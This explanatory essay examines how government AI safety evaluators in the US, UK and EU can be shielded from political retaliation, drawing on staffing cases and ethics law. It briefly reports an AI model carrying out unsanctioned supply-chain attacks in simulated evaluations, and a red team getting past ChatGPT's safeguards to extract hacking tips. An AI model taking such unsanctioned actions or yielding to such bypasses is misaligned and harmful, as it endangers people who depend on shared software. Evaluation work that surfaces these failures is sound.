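# Protecting government AI safety staff from political retaliation

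## Who the staff are and what counts as retaliation

Government AI safety staff are the technical officials who test advanced AI models, write guidance on how to measure and secure them, and in some places enforce rules against the companies that build them. Most of the posts are new. The United States and the United Kingdom each set up a testing institute in 2023, and the European Union followed in 2024 with an office that supervises AI models under its AI Act. A finding from one of these bodies can delay a product, drive away a company's customers or contradict a minister who has praised the technology, so companies and politicians sometimes have a reason to act against the staff who produced it. Most of the known remedies come from older parts of government that have faced the same problem for longer, including science agencies, statistical offices and the inspectors general who act as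 internal watchdogs in US departments.

The largest group of staff are model evaluators, who build tests and run AI models through them. As IFP, a Washington think tank, described the work in May 2026, an evaluator tries different "scaffolding" (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) until the model performs at its best. She then reads hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a task, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. Much of this work relies on judgement that a hostile reader can dispute.

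Security researchers attack the models. At the British institute, a team under the computer scientist Xander Davies bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the fault. Standards scientists work more slowly. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Enforcement engineers, mainly in Brussels, check whether a company's tests and documents meet its legal duties.

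### The three AI bodies

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified tests for dangers to national security such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to tests before and after release.

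The centre began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first change, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on 3 June 2025 (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The new tasks he listed stressed demonstrable risks, foreign systems and American dominance of international standards. The list supports IFP's reading of the change as a turn towards national security and foreign developments. It also supports Carvao's (2025) view, in an opinion piece, that the change was a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

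The second change was in vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the idea to remarks in July 2025 in which Trump objected to the word "artificial". By early November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its published task list is nearly word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The older abbreviation, CAISI, is more familiar and still appears on NIST's own page.

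UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its staff test leading models before and after release, advise ministers and allied governments on what the models can do, and fund outside research into making them safer. It has no regulatory powers, but it does have a good deal of influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, publish alongside new models have listed several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

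The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office's engineers supply the technical case, but the Commission, whose members are politicians, decides whether to impose a fine.

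### What retaliation is, and three things it resembles

Retaliation means harming an official because of an honest finding, opinion or report, or because of a presumed allegiance, and not because of misconduct or poor work. Dismissal is the obvious form, but retaliation can also be a transfer to a post with nothing to do, the loss of access to data, a fixed-term contract that a manager lets lapse, or a public attack by name. The finding has to be honest but not necessarily correct, so the definition still covers an official who used competent methods in good faith and turned out to be wrong. "Presumed allegiance" covers people who have published nothing but are harmed for what others suppose they believe, or for where they used to work.

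Insulation is any rule or arrangement that makes retaliation harder, more visible or more damaging to whoever attempts it. It doesn't have to make retaliation impossible. For example, a minister who must give Parliament written reasons for removing an official can still remove them, but has to defend the reasons in public.

Governments also do lawful things that hurt technical staff and can look much like retaliation from outside. The most common is a change of priorities, as in Lutnick's statement of June 2025, in which an elected government with new aims for a unit told it to work on different problems. A scientist whose project ended as a result might have lost years of work, but not because of anything she had found. It would look more like retaliation if the department had left the programme alone and closed only her project, a week after her project had embarrassed a particular company.

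Dismissal for poor work is also lawful. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model cannot write working malware, and colleagues discover that her software had cut the model off after a few steps. If she has already had two warnings about the same fault, her manager may dismiss her, whether or not the report was welcome. But evaluation involves so many choices that a determined critic can find something to call an error in almost any report. A fair test is whether the manager would have treated the same fault the same way if the result had pleased everyone.

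Staff can also be excluded because of a real conflict of interest. US criminal law bars federal employees from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests. A researcher who joins from OpenAI and still holds its shares must normally stay off work that could affect their value, at least until she sells them. That exclusion is narrow, and she can end it herself. Excluding someone from a whole job because of a former employer in which she no longer has any stake is much harder to justify. The White House raised this question when it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI in April 2026.

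Motives are often mixed. A government can resent a report and also have a sound reason to reorganise the unit that wrote it. Outsiders then have to rely on circumstantial evidence: how soon the act followed the finding, whether colleagues in the same position were treated the same way, and whether anyone had written down the stated reason beforehand.

### Protecting an agency, a leader, an employee or a finding

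People who call for "independence" can mean protection for any of four things, and a rule that protects one may not protect the others.

No statute sets out CAISI's role. Transformer argues that putting it into law, as the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would do, would help insulate the centre and stop a hostile administration from easily abolishing it. That is probably right about the centre's survival, but a law requiring CAISI to exist and test models would leave open who runs it, whether its evaluators keep their jobs and whether anyone outside government reads the results.

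Fixed terms protect a leader, as do for-cause rules, which allow removal only for listed reasons such as neglect of duty. These protections help the staff below if the leader is willing to defend them, but not if the leader is the one applying the pressure. Dismissal rules and rights of appeal are the main protections for individual employees, but a government that cannot easily fire a scientist can still withhold her report. Something similar happened at CAISI in 2026. According to Transformer, the centre's testing and research continued, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments.

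Protecting a finding also doesn't necessarily protect the person responsible for it. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau released weak employment figures. The figures came out on schedule and remained public. But the next head of a statistical office may be less willing to publish such figures, so protection for findings and protection for people depend on each other over time.

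### Why AI staff are unusually exposed

AI evaluators differ from other officials who deliver bad news partly because there are so few of them. The Star put UK AISI at roughly 100 employees, and the institute counts more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reported that UK AISI has over three times as many people as CAISI, which would leave the American centre with a few dozen. In a group that size, only a handful of people can have written a given report on, say, biological weapons, so leaving their names off protects them very little. Two former officials who talked about CAISI in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for people still working there. This is evidence of fear, not of retaliation, but fear alone can lead evaluators to soften a report.

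Many of the staff also come from the companies whose models they test. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at CAISI, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments probably can't avoid this, since a few firms hold most of the practical knowledge. But critics can use the same work history to allege bias in either direction. They can call a former OpenAI researcher soft when she clears an OpenAI model, bitter when she faults it, and partisan when she faults a competitor's.

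High pay in industry partly protects government safety staff, but it also makes them easier to push out. IFP based its cost estimates for CAISI on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and argued that the centre would have to pay more than that to compete with industry for senior researchers. Davies, the British red-teamer, turned down a technology job in San Francisco to work for the government. People with offers like that have less to fear from speaking their minds, but a few months of blocked projects may be enough to make them leave, and a resignation creates no decision for a court to review. Those who expect to return to industry have another reason to be cautious, because the company they are testing could be their next employer.

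Finally, companies give evaluators much of their access to models voluntarily. CAISI works through agreements that companies are free to decline, and the UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to hand over an unreleased model. On 28 September 2026 the institute published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute will want to see OpenAI's next model before release, and OpenAI can refuse. An evaluator's superiors may therefore tell her that good relations with the company come first, even if nobody in politics intervenes.

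This argument has limits, because companies get free expert testing from the arrangement, and ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The EU AI Office has the legal power to demand information, so it depends much less on goodwill. Its staff face a different pressure, because companies have far more reason to fight a finding that can lead to a fine of hundreds of millions of euros.

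### Officers and employees in US law

How far Congress can protect any of these people depends on whether they are principal officers, inferior officers or employees, a constitutional distinction with no direct counterpart in the UK or EU. Under the Appointments Clause of the US Constitution, the President nominates principal officers, such as the Secretary of Commerce, and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers without Senate confirmation. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court described inferior officers as those whose work Senate-confirmed officials direct and supervise at some level. Everyone else in the civil service is an employee.

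Whether someone is an officer or an employee depends more on power than on rank or salary. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court treated someone as an officer if she holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under the laws of the United States. It held that administrative law judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, were officers because they ran hearings, ruled on evidence and could punish misconduct in the hearing room.

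The category matters because the Supreme Court reads the Constitution as giving the President broad power to remove officers who exercise executive power. Congress has the least room to restrict the removal of principal officers. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court struck down for-cause protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress has had more room with inferior officers, and the most with employees, who make up nearly all of the protected civil service.

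On this test a CAISI evaluator is almost certainly an employee, because she writes reports that no company has to obey. The director is probably one too, because the post rests on a departmental decision and carries no power to bind anyone, though a court might disagree. That could change under a draft bill known as the Great American AI Act, which would have CAISI license and oversee the private organisations that audit AI models. An official who grants and withdraws licences looks much more like an officer. If Congress gives the head of CAISI more authority over the industry, it weakens its own constitutional basis for protecting that person from the President.

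## How governments remove or sideline technical staff

An evaluator's legal status determines which rules apply when her department wants to remove her. But the department can usually choose among several methods, and the gentler ones tend to leave the least evidence.

### The employer's tools

Dismissal is the easiest method to see. In the United States, the head of the agency or a manager acting for the head makes the decision. A career employee who has finished her probation is entitled to written reasons first, while an at-will appointee, whom the government can remove at any time, may get none. Either way, the personnel office records a dated separation, so the person has a specific action to contest. When a government dismisses people openly, it is clear who acted and when, and only the reason is open to argument. For example, on his first full day back in office in January 2025, Trump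 removed all 15 advisers on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity failures (Krebs on Security, 2025).

Governments can avoid firing an employee by pressuring her to resign, which makes the departure look like her decision. A superior tells her that the job is over and that a quiet exit would be better for everyone. Nobody has to write down a reason, and her file holds a resignation letter in her own words. US law lets employees challenge a resignation as forced, but they have to prove the coercion, which often took place in a conversation with no witnesses.

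Reassigned staff keep their grade and salary but lose their previous work. Managers can generally order a reassignment on the ground that the organisation needs the person elsewhere. The EU's staff rules allow transfers "solely in the interest of the service", which is broad enough to cover most transfers a manager might want. On paper, each reassignment is an ordinary move between two posts, and even a large batch can be hard to interpret. In 2017 the US Interior Department reassigned more than two dozen senior executives, including Joel Clement, a climate policy specialist whom it sent to an office that collects royalties from oil and gas companies. The department's inspector general could not determine whether the reassignments had complied with the law, because the department had not documented its reasons for choosing those people.

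A staff member whose reporting line changes may keep her desk and title, but someone else now sets her priorities, reads her drafts and perhaps assesses her performance. The heads of the two offices can arrange this between themselves. A formal loan of staff, which the US government calls a detail, creates paperwork, but if somebody just asks her to start sending results to a different person, the only record may be an email.

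A post is usually abolished by the department head, or by Congress withdrawing the money for it. The change will show in a budget or an organisation chart, but these list positions, not the people in them. US agencies must give a ground, such as reorganisation or lack of funds, and then rank the affected staff by set criteria to decide who goes. The ranking is a good record of how the agency chose among people, but not of why it thought that particular post was surplus.

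A line manager can usually take away someone's duties without anyone else's approval. An evaluator stops being invited to meetings with developers, or a colleague starts running the tests she designed. Her personnel file doesn't change, and in practice nobody has to give her a reason. A whole unit can lose its duties in the same way. In June 2026, some officials believed that an executive order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Gizmodo. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for information on software vulnerabilities. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites CNBC's observation that, at the launch, the White House named several federal bodies as participants but not CAISI.

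Outsiders have the least chance of seeing why someone lost a security clearance, the government's permission to handle classified information. An agency's security officials make the decision and generally have to give the employee their reasons, but only as far as national security allows, and the file isn't public. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, could not review the merits of a clearance decision. Staff who suspect reprisal for whistleblowing can appeal through a separate, narrower process. An employee whose job requires a clearance also loses the job, for a reason that suggests she can't be trusted. CAISI's published tasks describe unclassified tests, so some of its evaluators may be able to work without a clearance, but those who deal with the intelligence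 agencies probably can't.

### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

Several of these tools appear in the recent history of CAISI's leadership. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the centre. The administration was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that talks had broken down earlier that year over how the Pentagon could use the company's models in classified settings. Lawsuits followed, and the government went on to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually keeps for foreign adversaries. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the company had refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

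Burns was gone within days, and there are two accounts of how it happened. According to MeriTalk's summary, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department's account appeared on 23 April in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department had picked Burns but selected Chris Fall while Burns was still in onboarding. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A note under the article says an earlier version described Burns as leaving CAISI. The change fits the department's position that he had not fully started the job.

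The accounts conflict on whether Burns ever held the position, but not really on the reason, because Commerce didn't give one. A wish to go in "a different direction" is compatible with the Post's explanation and many others. Later coverage mostly agrees with the Post. Transformer attributes the removal partly to antipathy towards Anthropic, and ABC News describes a director whom the government hired and then fired. But much of this coverage may rely on the Post's anonymous sources, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

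Burns had published nothing at CAISI, so nobody can have been reacting to his findings there. If the Post is right, the White House acted because it inferred his allegiance from a line on his CV, which Commerce could have read before offering him the job.

The department's statement did not argue that Burns had a conflict of interest, though the government could reasonably have done so. An administration that is fighting a company in court may not want a former employee of that company to run the tests of its models. Burns could have stood aside from decisions about Anthropic, as officials with such conflicts commonly do. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a director who stood aside from one of them would have missed a large part of the work.

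Fall was a more conventional choice. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, and Commerce praised his scientific leadership. In early May, soon after he arrived, Commerce announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. CAISI's standing improved only briefly. Later that month, Commerce removed the agreements' details from its website without explanation, Transformer reported, and in June the administration halted CAISI's public assessments.

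The government clashed with Anthropic again in June. The Commerce Department put export controls on the company's new models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted them after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. If Anthropic described their view correctly, CAISI's experts had reached a conclusion that helped a company their own department was restricting. No public evidence connects this episode with Fall's departure.

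On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after about three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) noted that the department gave no reason, and why he left is still unknown. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had taken office only on 30 June, so he must have started looking almost at once, well before the resignation became public, which makes the official's account more believable. But the department's April statement had called Fall "the next Director" and hadn't mentioned a short stay. He may have agreed privately to serve temporarily. He may also have left because of the halt to publications, the loss of work to other bodies, or something unrelated to CAISI.

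Raman became acting director while also running NIST. According to Straight Arrow News, Fall was the third head of the testing centre to leave in about a year. In July the department expected to name a successor within weeks, but ABC News found in November that the centre still had no permanent leader. Someone running all of NIST has little time to defend a few dozen evaluators, even though appointing an acting head isn't a punishment for anyone.

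### From the Commerce Department to the White House

The next change affected people below the director. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

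In the same report, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns left and Fall arrived, so the White House may have helped run CAISI throughout Fall's time there.

On 8 November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, cited two former government officials who said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It isn't clear whether this was the October plan in operation or a milder substitute. The names of the three officials are not public, and it isn't known whether they agreed to go or who now assesses their work. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

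Such an informal arrangement is harder to resist because staff have no order to appeal, and the Commerce Department remains their employer on paper. An evaluator who gets a comment on her draft from the White House may not know whether it is advice or an instruction. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Their concern is about what the arrangement permits, and they have not so far reported an altered finding.

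Others see the change as a promotion for the centre. Those who favour closer ties argue that safety officials who are closer to the President would have more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The argument has some merit, because a warning about a model is useful only if someone with the power to act hears it in time, and a test result that has to pass through NIST and then Commerce may arrive late. If the Post's account of Burns is right, CAISI's distance from the White House hadn't protected him anyway.

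The argument is weaker on money than on prominence, since UK AISI has a much larger budget despite being inside an ordinary department. Attention from the White House is also unreliable. In the same month as the planned move, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI "czar" to coordinate the government's work on AI, so Kratsios and Cairncross may no longer be the people whose attention matters most.

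### The 2025 cuts to automated-driving staff

An earlier American case involved far more people and a much clearer conflict of interest. In February 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, lost about 4 per cent of its staff (Laing, 2025, *U.S. auto safety agency that’s probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*). ZME Science reported the loss as roughly 30 people, which implies a staff of about 750. Many of them worked in the Office of Vehicle Automation Safety, a small group that examines self-driving systems.

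The cuts came from the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a drive under Elon Musk to shrink the federal workforce. Musk also runs the carmaker Tesla, which was the subject of eight active NHTSA investigations at the time, many of them about its Autopilot driving software. This was an obvious conflict of interest, and *Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency* (Condon, 2025) described the layoffs as cuts to the body that oversees Musk's own company. Senator Edward Markey had already protested in a letter to the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, on 20 February (Senator Markey's office, 2025). He accused Trump of illegally undermining the workforce and cited press reports on two recent Tesla investigations. One, from October 2024, followed a fatal collision, and the other, from January 2025, concerned a feature called Actually Smart Summon.

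The official explanation was that the administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government, who are mostly recent hires and the easiest to remove. The automation office was created only in 2023, so a large share of its staff were still on probation, according to All Global News' *NHTSA Self-Driving Safety Staff Hit by DOGE Cuts*. That is a weak source, but the reasoning is sound, because any cut aimed at new staff will fall hardest on a new office. NHTSA also lost researchers who studied impaired driving, a subject in which Tesla had no special interest. However, several of the dismissed staff came from the office that investigates defects, which had been scrutinizing Tesla more closely.

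Many of the dismissal letters that agencies sent to probationary staff that month cited poor performance. William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco who heard a lawsuit over the mass dismissals, called this a sham. A false reason usually suggests that the employer is hiding something, which here seems to have been a mass layoff rather than a grudge against particular people.

Musk clearly stood to gain from a weaker regulator, and critics cited by Carscoops pointed to his conflict of interest. In the same article, a Tesla manager who wasn't speaking for Musk argued that NHTSA needed more employees. That view is consistent with Tesla's interests, because a company that wants to sell driverless cars needs officials who can write rules for them and approve new designs. The public evidence establishes that Musk had an interest, but not that he or anyone at DOGE singled out the automation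 staff.

### Telling retaliation from reorganisation

Officials seldom write down a retaliatory motive, so courts infer it from other evidence. Under US whistleblower law, an employee can make the first part of her case by showing that the official who acted against her knew what she had disclosed and acted soon afterwards. The agency must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. In *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999), a federal appeals court told judges to weigh how strong the agency's stated reasons were, how much motive its officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle.

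Burns had disclosed nothing, so Burns could not have used this law. An outside observer can still use the same kinds of evidence, and can also ask how selective the act was and whether it departed from normal procedure. Each sign counts against the official explanation only to the extent that it would be surprising if that explanation were true.

The speed of Burns's removal is weak evidence of political retaliation, because this administration evidently reverses appointments quickly for all kinds of reasons. In April 2025 Trump moved to replace Gary Shapley as acting head of the US tax agency three days after selecting him, following a complaint from the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Doubts about Shapley's loyalty are an unlikely explanation, since he was a conservative hero for his accusations about the investigation of Hunter Biden's taxes. The order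 of events in Burns's case is stronger evidence, since the White House reportedly noticed the Anthropic job and then had him removed, but that account rests on anonymous sources. At NHTSA the timing is very weak evidence, because the cuts came weeks after a new Tesla investigation but also in the first weeks of a new government that was cutting nearly everywhere.

The two cases differ more clearly in how selective they were. The White House singled out one man, Burns, and the reported objection was to one of his former employers. He had also worked at OpenAI, but no objection to that was reported. DOGE's drive, by contrast, had affected at least 270,000 government workers by ZME Science's count.

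Within NHTSA, the automation office seems to have lost more than its share of staff, but a neutral rule can produce that result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the office had 10 people, 6 of them on probation, and the rest of the agency had 740, 24 of them on probation. A rule that dismissed every probationer would remove 60 per cent of the office and about 3 per cent of everyone else, even though nobody had singled the office out. Comparing probationers in the automation office with probationers in other offices is more useful. If managers spared many probationers elsewhere but hardly any in the automation office, there would be strong reason to suspect that they had targeted it.

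Employers normally raise objections to a candidate's background before choosing him. Commerce replaced Burns after choosing him, so someone had reopened a settled decision. The White House may have intervened, or it and Commerce may have communicated badly, which the White House complained about in October. The dismissals at NHTSA also broke with normal practice, because the reasons given were shams, but agencies across the government were doing the same thing at the time.

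There is no other new director from a company on good terms with the administration to compare Burns with. Paul Christiano once worked at OpenAI, but he came to the centre from a non-profit research group, under the previous government, and held a lower post. The administration's treatment of Anthropic provides some evidence, however. As Mitchell noted, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos model while Burns was leaving. If the government could trust Anthropic's software with intelligence work, it is harder to argue that a former employee was a security risk.

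On this evidence, the White House probably did remove Burns because of his presumed allegiance. The Post's explanation is the only specific one available, and it accounts for both the choice of Burns and the late reversal. That conclusion could change if an official spoke on the record, or if a memo from before the appointment showed doubts about his management experience. The road-safety cuts do not meet the test for retaliation. Musk should never have had influence over staffing at his own regulator, but that would be true even if an entirely mechanical rule had determined who was cut. NHTSA's list of probationary staff in February 2025, marked to show who stayed, would largely settle whether the cuts were retaliatory.

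Nobody outside the government knows whether Fall left by choice or was forced out, so there is nothing to test yet. The transfer of the three CAISI officials is also unresolved. An observer would want to know what each had recently worked on, whether anyone at a similar level stayed, and whether the coordination problems were documented before the plan to move them.

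## Harassment, lawsuits and conflict-of-interest claims against individuals

Companies, campaigners, legislators and foreign governments can make an evaluator's job unpleasant, expensive or legally dangerous, even though they can't transfer her or take away her duties. They can also press her department to act against her, most easily by alleging a conflict of interest. Departments can't ignore such claims, because some are correct.

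### Missy Cummings and Tesla

In October 2021 NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, chose Missy Cummings as its senior adviser for safety. She was an engineering professor at Duke University and a former Navy pilot who studied how people use automated machines. According to KTVZ's *Tesla fan attacks on government's new safety advisor are 'calculated'*, she had researched the limits of the driver-monitoring system in Tesla's Model 3. She had also said Tesla should restrict its Autopilot software to the kinds of road it was meant for.

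Elon Musk responded on Twitter within days to NHTSA's choice of Cummings as a safety adviser. "Objectively, her track record is extremely biased against Tesla," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Tesla Fans, Musk in Uproar as NHTSA Taps 'Biased' Safety Adviser* (2021). Cummings offered to meet him, but he didn't reply on Twitter. More than 28,000 people signed a petition by Tesla fans for a review of her appointment, citing "conflict of interest and bias". She then received many abusive messages, including death threats, and deleted her Twitter account. There is no public evidence that Musk asked anyone to threaten her, but he had drawn her to the attention of a very large and loyal audience.

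The petition's two complaints were not equally strong. Cummings sat on the board of Veoneer, a Swedish company that promoted lidar, a laser-based sensor that Musk has scorned and rival carmakers have adopted. She also held Veoneer shares, Electrek reported. An official whose shares might rise if Tesla's approach looked unsafe has an ordinary financial conflict of interest, regardless of who complains about it. She had also agreed to testify for the family of Jeremy Banner, who died when his Model 3 hit a lorry in Florida in 2019. By December 2021 the family had a new expert and was asking to delay the trial so that lawyers could question that person, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021).

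The complaint about bias mostly concerned her research and published opinions. Agencies hire experts partly because they have reached conclusions about the subject. If criticising a product disqualified someone from advising on it, NHTSA could only have hired people who had never studied Autopilot closely or who had studied it and approved of it.

NHTSA ordered Missy Cummings to stay out of all matters relating to Tesla, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA Safety Advisor Dr. Mary "Missy" Cummings ordered to recuse herself*. The site covers Tesla for its fans and is a weak source, so its figure of $400,000 for her Veoneer pay also needs caution. If the report is right, the recusal covered much of her work. MPR News (2025) reports that part of her job was to study data from crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and she recalled seeing "crash after crash after crash, predominantly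 Teslas."

She may have been free to study data covering every manufacturer while staying out of investigations of Tesla, since US ethics rules often treat the two differently. If so, the agency could use her expertise on the general problem but not on the company with the most crashes in her data. She held the post for about a year. In 2023 she said she was "not anti-Tesla" but opposed irresponsible uses of new technology (Fortune, 2023).

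### How the American conflict rules work

In the US, section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids an employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would have a direct and predictable effect on her finances. An investigation of one company is a particular matter, and a test of one company's model probably is too. The law treats the finances of her spouse and minor children as her own, along with those of any organisation where she is a board member or is negotiating for a job. An evaluator who starts job talks with an AI company therefore has to stop working on its models, even if she never takes the job.

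Regulations exempt up to $15,000 of an employee's shares in the companies directly involved in a matter, but only if the shares trade publicly.

A separate regulation covers recent employers. For a year after leaving a company, an official should stay off matters in which the company is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt her impartiality. The period is two years if the company gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning that she was going into government.

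The employee is the person first responsible for noticing a conflict, and she can ask the agency's ethics official for advice. If the only problem is a former employer, a designated superior can let her do the work if the government's need for her outweighs doubts about her impartiality. A waiver for a financial interest is harder to get. The official responsible for her appointment must find that the interest is too small to be likely to affect her integrity, and must sign the waiver before she starts the work. Where practicable, that official first consults the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the ethics rules across the executive branch.

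Suppose an evaluator joins CAISI eight months after leaving a privately held AI company and still owns $400,000 of its shares. CAISI is about to test the company's next model. A bad result could delay the release and cut the value of her shares, so section 208 bars her from working on the test. The exemption for small holdings doesn't apply, and a waiver is unlikely because the shares are worth about twice the top of the ordinary federal salary scale. If she held $3,000 of shares, she would have a reasonable case for a waiver. The $400,000 holding might also keep her off tests of a close competitor's models, if a failure in those tests would clearly send customers to her old company.

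She can solve most of this by selling. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate that lets her postpone capital gains tax if she moves the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. But private companies often restrict when former staff can sell, so she may have to wait for a buyer or for the company's permission. If she sells in her first month, the criminal bar ends, but the rule on former employers applies for three more months, until a year after she left the company. During those months her superior could reasonably let her run the test if nobody else had the skill, perhaps with a colleague from elsewhere checking the scores.

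Critics may reasonably want stricter rules, since a former employee may still have friends at the company, a grudge against it or hopes of returning more than a year after leaving. But strict rules can quickly disqualify much of a small team. Suppose five people at CAISI can test a model's hacking skills, and three of them once worked for its developer, one within the past year. The federal rules would normally leave four people for the test, if none of them holds shares in the developer. A ban on everyone who had ever worked there would leave two. If those two came from competitors, the developer could object to them as well.

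The developer would also have removed the people who best understood how its systems work. A company can therefore gain a lot from a broad recusal even if it sincerely believes the evaluators are biased. The objection to Collin Burns went further than recusal, because he reportedly lost the CAISI directorship altogether over a past job at Anthropic.

### Recusal petitions against Lina Khan

In June 2021, Lina Khan, already known for her criticism of Amazon, became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law. Within weeks, Amazon and Facebook, which soon renamed itself Meta, petitioned for her to step aside from their cases. Meta objected to her past statements about the company and its market power, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rebuffed by FTC on Barring Khan From Within Merger Case* explains, and didn't claim that she stood to make money.

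The first ruling came in the FTC's monopoly lawsuit against Meta. In August 2021 Khan and two other commissioners voted to file an amended complaint, and Meta asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that Khan's vote violated due process and ethics rules. Judge James Boasberg refused on 11 January 2022, according to the FTC. He reasoned that Khan acted more like a prosecutor than a judge when she voted to sue, and that the law doesn't expect prosecutors to be neutral about a defendant.

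Meta sought Khan's recusal again when it wanted to buy Within, a maker of virtual-reality apps. Its argument was stronger this time because the FTC can hear merger cases itself, so Khan would have helped decide the outcome. Reuters' *U.S. FTC denies Meta petition to recuse Khan from Within Unlimited review* (2023) reports that the commission rejected the petition without her taking part. Amazon also failed to get Khan recused, and she voted in favour when the FTC sued the company in September 2023.

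Khan prevailed each time, but Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejected Ethics Advice for Khan Recusal on Meta Case* (2023) revealed that the agency's top ethics official had advised her to step aside to avoid an appearance of bias. The official had also concluded that taking part would not break the ethics rules, and had left the decision to her. The official was later revealed to have owned Meta shares while giving the advice, and the FTC had to defend the official, as MLex's *FTC defends ethics official who held Meta stocks amid controversy* reported.

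An AI evaluator's work is closer to an investigator's than to a judge's, so her earlier technical opinions should count against her even less than Khan's did. But Khan ran the agency, and the companies had to file formal petitions that required a reply. A company that dislikes a junior evaluator can phone her director, who can quietly give the next test to someone else without issuing a ruling she could contest.

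### Andreas Georgiou

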